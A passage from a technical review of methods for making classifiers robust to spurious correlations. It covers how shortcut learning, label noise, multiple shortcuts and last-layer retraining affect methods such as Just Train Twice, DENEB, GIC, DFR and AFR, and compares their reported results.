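Some of Qiu and colleagues' own results support this. They made the Domino shortcut progressively harder, first distinguishing 0 from 1, then 7 from 9, then dresses from coats, and the harder shortcuts did less damage to the network's final performance. But on the hard Domino data, the truck-or-car shortcut still interfered considerably with learning to tell cats from dogs. Some shortcuts are evidently hard enough to hide the minority but still easy enough to cause harm. The disagreement is then over how common such shortcuts are in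 practice, which artificial datasets cannot settle.

More realistic datasets are harder, but they don't test this charge directly. According to its *Overview*, the SpuCo software package includes a digit dataset with adjustable shortcut difficulty and SpuCoAnimals, a large dataset drawn from ImageNet. SpuCoAnimals has four classes (landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs), and the image backgrounds act as shortcuts. On this dataset, *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) reports a worst-group accuracy of 8.3% for ERM, 36.7% for group DRO and 41.1% for group balancing. Group DRO and group balancing used the true groups, and both lowered average accuracy from 80% to about 50%. Even perfect group inference would probably leave worst-group accuracy low, so a poor score on SpuCoAnimals doesn't necessarily mean that the network failed to learn the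 shortcut first.

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used a text-to-image model to generate *Spawrious*, a dataset of about 152,000 photo-realistic images with spurious backgrounds. None of the group-robustness methods they tested with a pretrained ResNet-50 exceeded 70% accuracy on the hardest version. This supports the view that older benchmarks are too easy, but final accuracy does not show the order in which the network learned the features.

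On real text data, the shortcut and the core feature may not be separate enough for a network to learn one before the other. Qiu and colleagues report low Jaccard and containment scores on all the real datasets they tested. In MultiNLI and CivilComments, the two features often involve the same words, and deleting a negative word can change what a sentence means. Some labels are ambiguous even to human annotators.

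### When the early window closes

Even when a network does learn the shortcut first, its mistakes identify the minority only for a limited time. The length of this period varies by dataset, as the TAB experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA showed. The timing also depends on what a method measures. On Waterbirds, SPARE used epoch 2 and Just Train Twice did best at epoch 60, probably because a network's outputs can separate the groups before its predictions do.

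A network can stop making most of its training mistakes before it has finished moving away from the shortcut. In a Waterbirds run by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, accuracy on minority validation images kept rising as the training loss converged, while accuracy on majority images fell for many epochs before recovering. They interpret this as the network unlearning the shortcut, which is the image background. By then, few training mistakes remain for Just Train Twice to collect.

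TAB uses the whole loss history instead of the loss at a single epoch, but it can still miss much of the minority group. On a 15% sample of CelebA, TAB's smaller clusters contained about 41% of the minority examples. Upsampling these clusters raised the minority's share of the training set from 0.8% to 9.4%, which is still far from balanced. Qiu and colleagues did not test loss histories on their hard datasets, where the two groups' histories may be too similar to separate.

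### Several shortcuts at once

Real images often contain more than one shortcut, and a network may learn them at different times. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces a dataset called UrbanCars to study this. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each training image also has a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the label 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

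The first network's mistakes reveal different shortcuts depending on when its training stops. If it has learned only the background by then, its mistakes are the 5% of images with an uncommon background. When each of these is counted 19 times, the background no longer predicts the label. But the second object matches the label in 95% of these images, as it does in the rest, so the object shortcut remains as strong as before.

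If the network has instead learned both shortcuts equally well, the images it most reliably misclassifies are the 0.25% in which neither shortcut agrees with the label. Giving only these images a weight of 19² = 361 would neutralise both shortcuts. But in a training set of 10,000 images, nearly half the total weight would then fall on 25 images, which a large network could memorise.

Correcting one shortcut can also make a model do worse on some groups, and Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out when this happens in a linear model. A feature that is right with probability p has strength log(p/(1 − p)). A group's margin is the total strength of the features that agree with its label minus the total strength of those that disagree, and the model classifies the group correctly if the margin is positive. Correcting a shortcut removes its strength from this calculation.

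For example, suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time (a strength of 2.20) and each shortcut is right 95% of the time (a strength of 2.94). The table shows the margins for images in which the core feature is right.

| Background | Second object | Margin before correction | Margin after correcting the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | 8.09 | 5.14 |
| Uncommon | Common | 2.20 | 5.14 |
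| Common | Uncommon | 2.20 | −0.75 |
| Uncommon | Uncommon | −3.69 | −0.75 |

Before the correction, the model correctly classifies cars with a common background and an uncommon object, because the background offsets the misleading object. Once the model stops using the background, the object outweighs the core feature and the model gets these cars wrong. In this example, the errors come from losing a second shortcut that happened to help, not from relying more on the object.

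Alavi proves that correcting another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, though accuracy can fall in individual groups. The model classifies every group correctly only if the core feature is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined. The theory covers edits that randomise a shortcut in the input, but if the shortcuts are independent, perfect reweighting by background would produce the same distribution of features. In simulations, 98% of the predicted declines occurred when every training input was edited, but only 35% when half were. Partial corrections may therefore cause fewer declines, and weights inferred from early mistakes usually correct a shortcut only partially.

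In the model, with unlimited data and an imperfect core feature, a shortcut's final influence depends on how often it predicts the label correctly, not on how large or visible it is. A shortcut that the network learns late could therefore still influence the trained classifier, which gives some reason to doubt the reply that only strong shortcuts cause bias.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues test several methods, including Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure and EIIL. They conclude that many existing methods reduce reliance on one shortcut while increasing reliance on another. Worst-group accuracy can hide this effect because the worst group is usually the one in which both shortcuts are wrong. Li and colleagues therefore also measure how much accuracy drops when only the background is uncommon and when only the object is uncommon.

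### Pretrained networks and text

A pretrained network starts with some of the core feature already learned, so the shortcut is less likely to dominate early training. Qiu and colleagues note that a network trained on Waterbirds from random weights does not learn the core feature at all. With a pretrained network, the methods may have less to correct, but they also have a weaker signal for finding minority examples.

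Pretraining can also introduce shortcuts. Many "carton" images in ImageNet have a watermark in Chinese characters, and Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that networks use it to recognise cartons. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, was 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons when the watermark was present, even without fine-tuning on ImageNet. In such a case the model learned the shortcut during pretraining, so there are no early epochs of fine-tuning to examine.

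Standard tests may miss shortcuts of this kind. Wang, Lin and colleagues, in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, point out that researchers usually build test sets around the mistakes of ImageNet models. The shortcuts those models use may differ from the ones in CLIP's training data, so they built a dataset, CounterAnimal, to look for the ones in CLIP's data.

For text, *UNMASK* (August 2026) compares Just Train Twice on two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Both were trained on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. HANS tests the same task on sentence pairs that share many words, where word overlap is a misleading shortcut. SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews) and AG-News (the topic of news stories) test whether the models transfer to other tasks without more training. The table gives averages over three runs.

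| Test | BERT, ERM | BERT, Just Train Twice | RoBERTa, ERM | RoBERTa, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, worst group | 62.1% | 62.5% | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| HANS | 52.4% | 58.2% | 74.5% | 72.5% |
| SST-2 | 81.2% | 83.2% | 81.2% | 84.2% |
| AG-News | 66.8% | 54.2% | 57.6% | 66.5% |

On HANS, Just Train Twice helped BERT and slightly harmed RoBERTa. On AG-News, it helped RoBERTa and harmed BERT, but the harm is uncertain because BERT's scores with Just Train Twice had a standard deviation of 16 points across the three runs. RoBERTa's gain was much more consistent. Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI hardly changed for either model.

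*UNMASK* suggests that RoBERTa's mistakes reflect harder problems than simple shortcuts, and that upweighting those mistakes makes the problems worse. This fits its finding that BERT relied on nine of ten suspected shortcuts and RoBERTa on only six, which the researchers tested by editing the shortcuts out of the text. A model that relies less on shortcuts makes a larger share of its mistakes for other reasons. But the comparison did not measure which training examples Just Train Twice selected, or in what order either model learned its features.

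A simpler explanation also fits the HANS scores. Just Train Twice may have made both models less inclined to answer that the second sentence follows from the first, which helped only BERT, the model that gave this answer too often. With ordinary training, BERT almost always gave this answer, and it was right on fewer than 10% of the pairs in each category where the second sentence did not follow. Just Train Twice raised this to between 26% and 34%. RoBERTa's average accuracy on such pairs stayed at about 50%. If the two kinds of pair count equally, the overall scores imply that accuracy on pairs where the second sentence does follow fell by about 14 points for BERT and 4 for RoBERTa. (*UNMASK* describes accuracy on these pairs as above 97%, which does not match its overall scores.)

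Evidence on larger language models is less direct. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of examples contained a spurious pattern, such as an irrelevant date in correct answers. Accuracy often fell at 90%, but in several settings it barely changed or rose, so a pattern that is common in the training data does not always become a harmful shortcut in these models. Fine-tuning on example answers did better for questions about documents, while training on preferences between answers did better for arithmetic. Shuieh and colleagues tested the models only after training, so their results do not show whether a model that did pick up such a pattern learned it before the task.

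## When do a model's mistakes not point to the minority group?

A network can learn the shortcut first and still make most of its early mistakes on majority examples. At ρ = 0.95, the majority is 19 times as large as the minority, so even a low error rate there produces many mistakes. Wrong labels and unusually difficult images add mistakes unrelated to the shortcut.

Garg and colleagues use trees that send misclassified examples to "hard" branches. They calculate how many of a first model's mistakes come from the minority group. Suppose there are two classes, and the model predicts the class the shortcut indicates in all but a fraction ε of cases.

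1. In the majority the shortcut is right, so the model errs only when it departs from the shortcut. These errors make up ερ of the training set.
2. In the minority the shortcut is wrong, so the model errs whenever it follows the shortcut. These errors make up (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) of the training set.
3. The minority's share of all errors is therefore

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / (ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ))

This is the containment score, or precision, of the error set. It is 100% if the model always follows the shortcut and falls to 50% when ε equals the minority share, 1 − ρ.

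| Departure rate ε | ρ = 0.80 | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 92% | 72% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 83% | 50% | 16% |
| 0.10 | 69% | 32% | 8% |
| 0.20 | 50% | 17% | 4% |

Strong shortcuts therefore probably give a method more time to observe the early mistakes, but they also make the error set less pure at any given ε, because the minority is smaller.

Garg and colleagues give the 72% as an example for Waterbirds, but they assumed the 2% departure rate rather than measuring it. Their results on test images suggest a higher rate, since the easy branches kept 92.3% of the landbirds on land and 89.5% of the waterbirds on water. If the same rates held in the training set, the hard branches could contain as many as 380 majority images and only about 190 minority images, which would make the minority share about one third.

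The formula uses the same ε for both groups, but departures in the majority change the minority's share of the errors far more than departures in the minority do. At ρ = 0.95, raising the departure rate from 0.02 to 0.20 in the minority alone lowers that share from 72% to 68%, while raising it in the majority alone lowers the share to 21%.

### Wrong labels have the same effect

Now suppose that the first model follows the shortcut perfectly, but a random fraction η of the labels is wrong. The error set gains majority images with flipped labels, because those labels contradict the shortcut, and loses minority images with flipped labels, because those labels agree with it. The same formula applies, with η in place of ε. At ρ = 0.95 and 5% label noise, only half of the error set consists of true minority examples.

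Noise at about this level is realistic. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Duboudin, Dellandréa et al., 2023) cites an estimate that 3.3% of the labels in common image datasets are wrong. In a two-class task, that would lower the minority's share of the errors to 61% at ρ = 0.95 and 23% at ρ = 0.99. When the model also departs from the shortcut, the departure rate ε and the noise rate η combine to ε + η − 2εη. With 2% departures and 5% noise, the combined rate is 6.8%, and the minority's share at ρ = 0.95 is 42%.

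Upweighting a mislabelled image does more harm than upweighting an ordinary majority image, because it trains the model to predict the wrong class. With 5% label noise at ρ = 0.95, the error set contains 9.5% of the data. Weighting those samples by about 9.5 would make the shortcut useless for predicting the given labels, but it would also put a quarter of the total weight on mislabelled images.

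Label noise remains a problem even when the spurious feature of every image is known. If 5% of the Waterbirds labels flipped at random, the group "waterbird on land" would contain about 175 mislabelled landbirds and only about 53 correctly labelled images. Balanced sampling would then give a quarter of its weight to a group that is 77% mislabelled. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) suggests that weighting by true group size may be robust to random noise, but these counts are a reason to doubt that when one group is so small. The same paper notes that simple corrections to the loss, which protect ordinary training from noise, do not help methods that train a second model on the first one's mistakes.

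### Experiments with wrong labels

Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, ran the published code for Learning from Failure on coloured digits and for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, keeping the original settings but making some of the labels wrong. As the label noise increased, both methods did worse than ordinary training. The methods' scores for correctly labelled minority examples overlapped with those for mislabelled majority examples, so they gave extra weight to both.

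Ahn and Yun then compared more methods, tuning each on validation data with the same shortcut and noise as the training data. The table gives average accuracy on test sets without the spurious correlation. "Redrawn" is the fraction of training labels they replaced with a random class, which is sometimes the correct one. BFFHQ is a set of face photographs in which age and gender are correlated, and DENEB is Ahn and Yun's method.

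| Dataset | Redrawn | ERM | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | EIIL | DENEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ρ = 0.99 | 10% | 39.2% | 29.9% | 63.2% | 24.5% | 91.8% |
| Coloured digits, ρ = 0.95 | 50% | 70.1% | 58.0% | 77.2% | 42.3% | 94.6% |
| Corrupted photographs, ρ = 0.99 | 10% | 25.4% | 24.5% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 26.1% |
| Corrupted photographs, ρ = 0.95 | 50% | 31.9% | 29.7% | 24.5% | 22.7% | 35.3% |
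| BAR | 10% | 54.4% | 53.6% | 55.7% | – | 62.3% |
| BFFHQ | 10% | 71.4% | 54.4% | 70.2% | – | 75.2% |

Ahn and Yun conclude that methods relying on the given labels fail when some of those labels are wrong. This holds for Learning from Failure and EIIL in every test, but Just Train Twice still beat ERM by 24 points on the first set of digits. That is surprising because, if the first model followed colour perfectly, only about 9% of its errors would be correctly labelled minority images. The number of classes may have helped, because random labels for a handwritten 3 are spread over nine other digits. With a moderate weight on the errors, the shape of a 3 still occurs with the label 3 more often than with any other label.

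Whether label noise misleads these methods depends on whether the shortcut follows the true class or the recorded one. EIIL coped with 25% flipped labels in its original tests, but there the colour matched the recorded label for 80% to 90% of the digits, so colour must have followed the recorded labels, including the wrong ones. The mislabelled digits were therefore not concentrated among those with an unusual colour. In Ahn and Yun's data, where EIIL did poorly, the labels went wrong independently of the colours, so colour contradicts nearly every wrong label. Photographs mislabelled after they are taken presumably have the same kind of noise, unless the background misled the annotator.

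Even a little label noise can ruin a method. Duboudin and colleagues gave every digit class its own colour, without exceptions, and then assigned random labels to 1% of the training images. Each colour matched the same class in the test set, so a model could safely rely on colour. Standard training scored 99.2%, Just Train Twice 99.3% and Learning from Failure 63.9%. Learning from Failure's training collapsed after a few iterations and did not recover. Only mislabelled images contradicted the shortcut, so the method had nothing else to amplify. It also updates its sample weights throughout training, which may have worsened the damage.

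Results for Just Train Twice vary between papers. *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) reports that the method performed poorly even at a low rate of label noise, because it did not distinguish minority examples from mislabelled ones.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness by planting harmful examples in the training data. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and Dumitras, 2025) found that amplifying the apparent minority could raise an attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. Defences against such attacks identify suspicious examples in a similar way and delete minority examples along with the planted ones, which in one case lowered group robustness from 55% to 41%. Combining these defences with the methods that amplify the minority did not resolve the conflict.

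### Scores that ignore the label

Cleaning the labels first can remove minority examples along with the wrong labels. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) explains that methods for noisy labels usually trust examples with a low loss, whereas group-robustness methods look for the minority among examples with a high loss. When Ahn and Yun applied several cleaning methods to a dataset with about 5,000 wrong labels, most of the methods removed nearly all the wrong labels but also removed minority examples. Giving the true minority a weight of 50 during training protected it from removal. This required knowing which examples to protect, but it suggested emphasising the minority before dealing with the noise.

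DENEB does this with a score that does not use the labels:

1. Train a first model on all the data for a few epochs. After that, at the start of each epoch, select the examples with low loss and train only on those. They are mostly correctly labelled majority examples.
2. Compute the *entropy* of the model's output for every example, −Σ p log p, summing over the probabilities p that it gives to the classes. Entropy is low when the model is confident and high when it is unsure.
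3. Train the final model on examples drawn with probability proportional to their entropy, using a method that tolerates wrong labels. Ahn and Yun got the best results with generalised cross-entropy, the loss that Learning from Failure uses to amplify the shortcut.

A landbird in a forest might be mislabelled "waterbird". If the first model gives "landbird" a probability of 0.98, the entropy is 0.10, whatever the label. A waterbird in a forest has conflicting features, so the model might give the two classes probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, for an entropy of 0.67. DENEB would draw the waterbird about seven times as often as the mislabelled landbird. A loss-based method would strongly upweight the mislabelled landbird, because the model gives its recorded label a probability of only 0.02.

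Entropy identifies minority examples only if the first model is less confident about them. A model that relied only on the background would be just as confident that the waterbird in the forest was a landbird, and the two images would have the same entropy. Entropy therefore fails when ε = 0, where the enrichment formula gives a perfect error set. It can also pick out blurred or ambiguous majority images. In Ahn and Yun's experiments, the entropy scores still separated the majority from the minority well, regardless of label noise.

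Another option is to keep using losses but limit which samples a method can upweight. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) requires a simple rule for choosing them. Such a rule can select landbirds on water, but it can't select randomly mislabelled images without memorising them. On Waterbirds and CelebA with random label noise, this method did significantly better than Just Train Twice. The method depends on the minority group having a simple description, which the shortcut usually provides.

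A small set of examples with group labels could in principle help too. *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how upweighting each training example would change the loss on such a set, and adjusts the weights accordingly. An example gains weight only if it helps the worst-performing groups, so a high loss alone is not enough.

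### Examples that are hard for other reasons

A network can also misclassify a correctly labelled image because it is blurred, partly hidden or unlike the rest of its class. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well several difficulty scores identify the minority. A *coreset* is a small subset chosen to replace the full dataset, often based on how difficult the examples are. The study ranked examples by each score and computed the average precision, which for a random ranking roughly equals the minority's share of the data.

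Two scores did substantially better than chance on all five datasets in the main comparison. They were the entropy of the model's predictions, which supports Ahn and Yun's choice, and EL2N, which is the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. Counting how often a network learned and then forgot an example was less reliable. Its average precision was 23.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 4.7% for a random ranking, but only 35.9% on MetaShift, compared with 30.4% for a random ranking.

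Scores based on a pretrained network's features did little better than chance on the more realistic datasets. For example, ranking images by their distance from the centre of their class gave an average precision of 5.2% for the second-object shortcut in UrbanCars, compared with 5.0% for a random ranking. Fine-tuning the features raised this only to 6.8%. An image can be far from the centre of its class for many reasons, and an uncommon second object evidently adds little to the distance.

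Dharmasiri and colleagues also trained classifiers on the hardest 40% of each dataset, meaning the examples with the highest EL2N scores. Compared with training on a random 40%, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 58.2% to 74.6% but lowered it on CelebA from 58.9% to 38.3%. A 40% subset of Waterbirds with the groups balanced as far as possible gave 83.3%, and the easiest CelebA images gave 79.0%.

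A further experiment separated difficulty from group membership. The team used the true group labels to build small sets with the same number of images from each group, and varied only which images they took from each group. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, taking the hardest images gave worst-group accuracy comparable to or worse than taking random ones. Finding the right groups is therefore not enough, because a method that selects samples by the model's errors tends to pick a group's least typical members.

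For Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, by contrast, it hardly mattered which members of each group were in the error set, probably because Just Train Twice keeps the rest of the training set, whereas a small coreset contains only the selected images. Leaving out the hardest 3% of all examples also improved worst-group accuracy with some of the smallest coresets, perhaps because many of those examples were mislabelled or very unusual.

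### Training sets without a minority

At ρ = 1, the enrichment formula gives zero for any ε above zero. Any mistakes the model makes are then on majority examples, and there are no counterexamples to upweight.

In *BiasEdit*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on training data with no minority group. They trained small networks from scratch and chose the final version of each by its accuracy on validation data that also had no minority group. The table gives accuracy on majority and minority test images. "Amplified LfF" is a later version of Learning from Failure that makes the first network more biased.

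| Method | Coloured digits, majority | Coloured digits, minority | Waterbirds, majority | Waterbirds, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 100.0% | 0.6% | 95.1% | 21.7% |
| Learning from Failure | 100.0% | 1.1% | 83.5% | 39.9% |
| Amplified LfF | 100.0% | 0.7% | 48.4% | 63.1% |
| BiasEdit | 96.6% | 91.3% | 91.5% | 58.3% |

Reweighting had almost no effect on the digits. It seems to have helped on Waterbirds, where amplified LfF even beat BiasEdit on the minority images, but amplified LfF also misclassified more than half of the majority images. In a two-class task, a model that uses only the background averages 50% over the two groups, whether it predicts the class that usually appears with that background or the other class. Amplified LfF averaged 55.7%, less than ERM's 58.4%, so it probably came to rely on the background slightly in reverse and did not learn more about birds, which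 minority accuracy alone would not show.

BiasEdit averaged 74.9% because it creates the missing examples. It uses a vision-language model to list what each image shows, picks the attribute that best predicts each class, and uses an image editor to change either that attribute or the class. What a waterbird on land looks like is learned from the editor's pretraining data, not from the training set.

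Duboudin and colleagues show that majority images alone can sometimes be enough to train a classifier that doesn't depend on the spurious feature. Using training digits that all had their class's usual colour, they trained a network to remove from each image whatever a first classifier relied on, then trained a second classifier on the original and altered images. It scored 97.3% on digits that all had the same colour, compared with 18.8% for standard training, 12.5% for Just Train Twice and 9.8% for Learning from Failure. The original training images contained the digits' shapes, but no reweighting of those images could make a classifier use them.

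### How many errors can reweighting tolerate?

Kumar flags images whose predicted class changes when they are blurred. On Waterbirds, this method found 169 of the 240 minority images, a recall of 70.4%. It also flagged 293 majority images, so its precision was 36.6%.

Suppose each flagged image counts 19 times, the weight that would neutralise the shortcut if the flags were perfect. The majority then has a total weight of 293 × 19 + 4,262 = 9,829 and the minority 169 × 19 + 71 = 3,282. The majority's effective share drops from 0.95 to 0.75, about halfway to the target of 0.5.

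A larger weight cannot make up the difference. As the weight grows, the flagged images dominate the training set, and the effective share approaches the majority's share of the flagged images, which is one minus the precision, or 0.63 here. A single weight can therefore bring the effective share down to one half only if the precision is above one half. For an error set, this condition is equivalent to ε < 1 − ρ, by the enrichment formula.

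| Flagged images | Effective share at w = 19 | Limit as w grows |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| All 240 minority images, same precision | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| The same 169 minority images and no majority images | 0.58 | 0 |

On this measure, removing the false alarms would help much more than finding the missing minority images. Kumar argues instead that precision matters less than recall because upweighting a majority image does little harm. In Kumar's single run, worst-group accuracy reached 80.8%, not far below the 85.8% with true groups. But Kumar's sampling also gives the two classes equal weight, which more than doubles the weight of waterbirds and probably accounts for part of the gain.

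Class imbalance can also make upweighting the error set work when the set does not meet the condition on precision. This happened with Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, because the majority-group images in its error set came mostly from the rarer class.

### The case for more precise groups

Han and Zou argue in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* that earlier work paid too little attention to whether the inferred groups were correct. They attribute much of the gap between pseudo-groups and true groups to this neglect. Their method, GIC (group inference via data comparison), does not look for mistakes. It trains a classifier to predict the spurious feature itself, using a second dataset in which the groups have different proportions:

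1. Extract features from the training set and from the comparison set.
2. Train a classifier whose output ŝ predicts the label y well in the training set but has a different relationship to the label in the comparison set.
3. Combine each training example's label with its ŝ to get a pseudo-group, then apply any method that uses group labels.

In step 2, the classifier maximises

I(y; ŝ) + γ KL(P_train(y | ŝ) ‖ P_comparison(y | ŝ))

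The first term, mutual information, measures how much information ŝ contains about the label in the training set. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the relationship between ŝ and the label differs between the datasets, and γ sets its weight. The first term is large whether ŝ captures the bird or the background, but the second is positive only for the background, because the bird's relationship to the label is the same in both datasets.

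The comparison set can come from validation data, unlabelled test data or an uneven resampling of the training set. Han and Zou say that a slight difference in group proportions between the two sets is enough, but the strength of the signal depends heavily on the size of that difference. If the background agrees with the label in 95% of the training set and 50% of the comparison set, the divergence for a classifier that detects the background is 0.49. If it agrees in 90% of the comparison set, the divergence is 0.017. If the proportions are identical, the divergence is zero and the second term no longer favours the background over the bird.

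Han and Zou report that GIC had higher precision and recall than earlier inference methods on various datasets, and that its worst-group accuracy nearly matched the accuracy achieved with true group labels. GEORGE's large gain from purer clusters on CelebA also supports their argument.

Other evidence suggests that the most accurate groups are not always the most useful. Just Train Twice did better with its impure error set than with the true minority group. Han and Zou found that GIC tended to group images with similar content even when the official labels separated them. With Mixup, which blends pairs of images from different groups, these apparent mistakes sometimes led to higher worst-group accuracy than the true labels did.

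GIC does not protect against wrong class labels, because it defines its pseudo-groups partly by the recorded label. A landbird pictured in a forest but labelled as a waterbird would still be grouped with the waterbirds on land, even if GIC recognised every background correctly.

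## Which methods avoid the early-learning assumption, and what do they assume instead?

Some methods look for the minority using a fully trained network. They examine its predictions on examples it has not seen, compare it with a second network, or test how easily its predictions change. These methods don't need a moment in training when the network has learned only the shortcut, but most still need the network to rely on the shortcut at the end of training, and some need the shortcut to be the easier feature.

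### Retraining only the last layer

Several of these methods build on *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed for cases where a small set of examples has group labels:

1. Train a network with ERM on the whole training set.
2. Discard its last layer and keep the rest, which turns each input into a list of features.
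3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on held-out examples, with equal numbers from each group.

On Waterbirds, each fit in step 3 uses 532 images, 133 from each of the four groups, because the smallest groups in the validation set have only 133. Kirichenko and colleagues average ten fits on different random subsets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, about as high as with group DRO. The gains on text were smaller, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments.

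DFR uses group labels to identify the minority, so it doesn't depend on the order in which the network learned its features. It assumes instead that the last layer receives the core feature in a form a linear classifier can use. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a network trained on Waterbirds images at ρ = 1. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when the birds appeared on plain grey. Pretraining on ImageNet probably explains much of this result. In networks trained from scratch on joined images, retraining the last layer recovered the core feature almost completely at ρ = 0.95 and 0.99. It fell well short only at ρ = 1 when the task was telling cars from trucks, with handwritten digits as the shortcut.

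The assumption can fail if earlier layers detect the core feature but later ones drop it. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that this sometimes happens, and that retraining on features from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. A stronger pretrained feature extractor also helps. Izmailov and colleagues used one to reach 97% on Waterbirds with only ERM and DFR.

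### Low confidence on held-out examples

*Automatic Feature Reweighting* (AFR) replaces DFR's group labels with weights based on the network's own predictions. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network to convergence on 80% of the training set, then retrain its last layer on the other 20%. Each held-out example i gets a weight proportional to

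β exp(−γ pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, β is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class, and γ sets how strongly to favour poorly predicted examples. A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

AFR assumes that a converged network predicts held-out minority examples less well than held-out majority ones. This is plausible even if the network has memorised every minority example in its training set, since memorising one waterbird on land helps little with predicting another. AFR therefore doesn't require choosing when to stop training the first network, and it doesn't matter whether that network learned the shortcut first.

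For example, suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 for a waterbird on water and 0.10 for a waterbird on land. With γ = 4.4, the image on land gets exp(4.4 × 0.88) = 48 times the weight. Within a class, the ratio between two weights cannot exceed exp(γ), so offsetting a shortcut with majority share ρ requires γ to be at least log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), which is 2.94 at ρ = 0.95. On Waterbirds, γ = 4.4 reduced the two majority groups' share of the total weight from 95% to 54%, which is close to balanced.

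AFR reached 90.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments. It did better than Just Train Twice on every dataset except CivilComments, where it did slightly worse. AFR took on average 6% longer than ordinary training, while Just Train Twice took about three times as long.

One weakness is that a converged network has usually learned something about the core feature, so it classifies many minority examples correctly. Kumar's ERM network was right on 77.8% of landbirds on water and 57.3% of waterbirds on land. At these accuracies, on a held-out set with the same group proportions as the Waterbirds training set, about 45% of the network's mistakes would be minority images, but it would misclassify only 27% of minority images. AFR uses probabilities, which carry more information than a list of mistakes, but majority and minority examples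 can still have overlapping probabilities.

This overlap seems to limit AFR on CelebA. Blond men had the lowest accuracy and blond women the second lowest, but there are about 16 times as many blond women. Raising γ therefore gave blond women far too much weight before blond men had enough. With weights based on the true group sizes, the same retraining reached about 86%. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues also trained a small network to find the most balanced weights possible from the first network's predictions and the class labels, and it could not balance CelebA either. If the overlap is the cause, neither a better formula nor another method that uses only these predictions and labels would solve the problem.

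*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses held-out losses without a weighting formula. It selects the k highest-loss and k lowest-loss examples from each class, then retrains the last layer on them. If all the low-loss examples are from the majority and a fraction q of the high-loss examples are from the minority, the majority makes up 1 − q/2 of the retraining set. This share is 0.70 at q = 0.6 and falls to one half only if every high-loss example is from the minority.

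Their method may have an advantage when there are several shortcuts. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset with two independent shortcuts and supplied group labels for only one. Methods that used fewer group labels reduced reliance on both shortcuts more, presumably because high loss can identify examples that contradict either one.

Neither method solves the problem of mislabelled or unusually difficult images, because both give extra weight to any held-out example with a high loss. Retraining only the last layer probably limits the damage, because the network cannot learn new features to memorise these images.

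### Disagreement between two models

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) introduces *selective last-layer finetuning* (SELF), which can choose held-out examples without looking at their labels. It selects up to 500 examples on which the predictions of the trained network and a second model differ most. The second model can be an earlier checkpoint of the same network, or the same network with some of its last-layer inputs randomly switched off (*dropout*). Someone then supplies class labels for the selected examples, and SELF finetunes the last layer on them with the classes balanced.

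LaBonte and colleagues explain why disagreement should be higher on the minority. Suppose both models use the same features and differ only in how they weight them. Let c be the core feature's value, s the shortcut's value, and αc + βs a model's output, with α + β the same for both models. The difference between their outputs is then

(β₁ − β₂)(s − c)

The shortcut s and the core feature c have the same sign in a majority example, so they partly cancel when one model's output is subtracted from the other's, whereas in a minority example they have opposite signs and their sizes add. If the core feature has size 1 and the shortcut has size 0.5, the models disagree three times as much on the minority example (1.5 against 0.5). This holds whichever model relies more on the shortcut.

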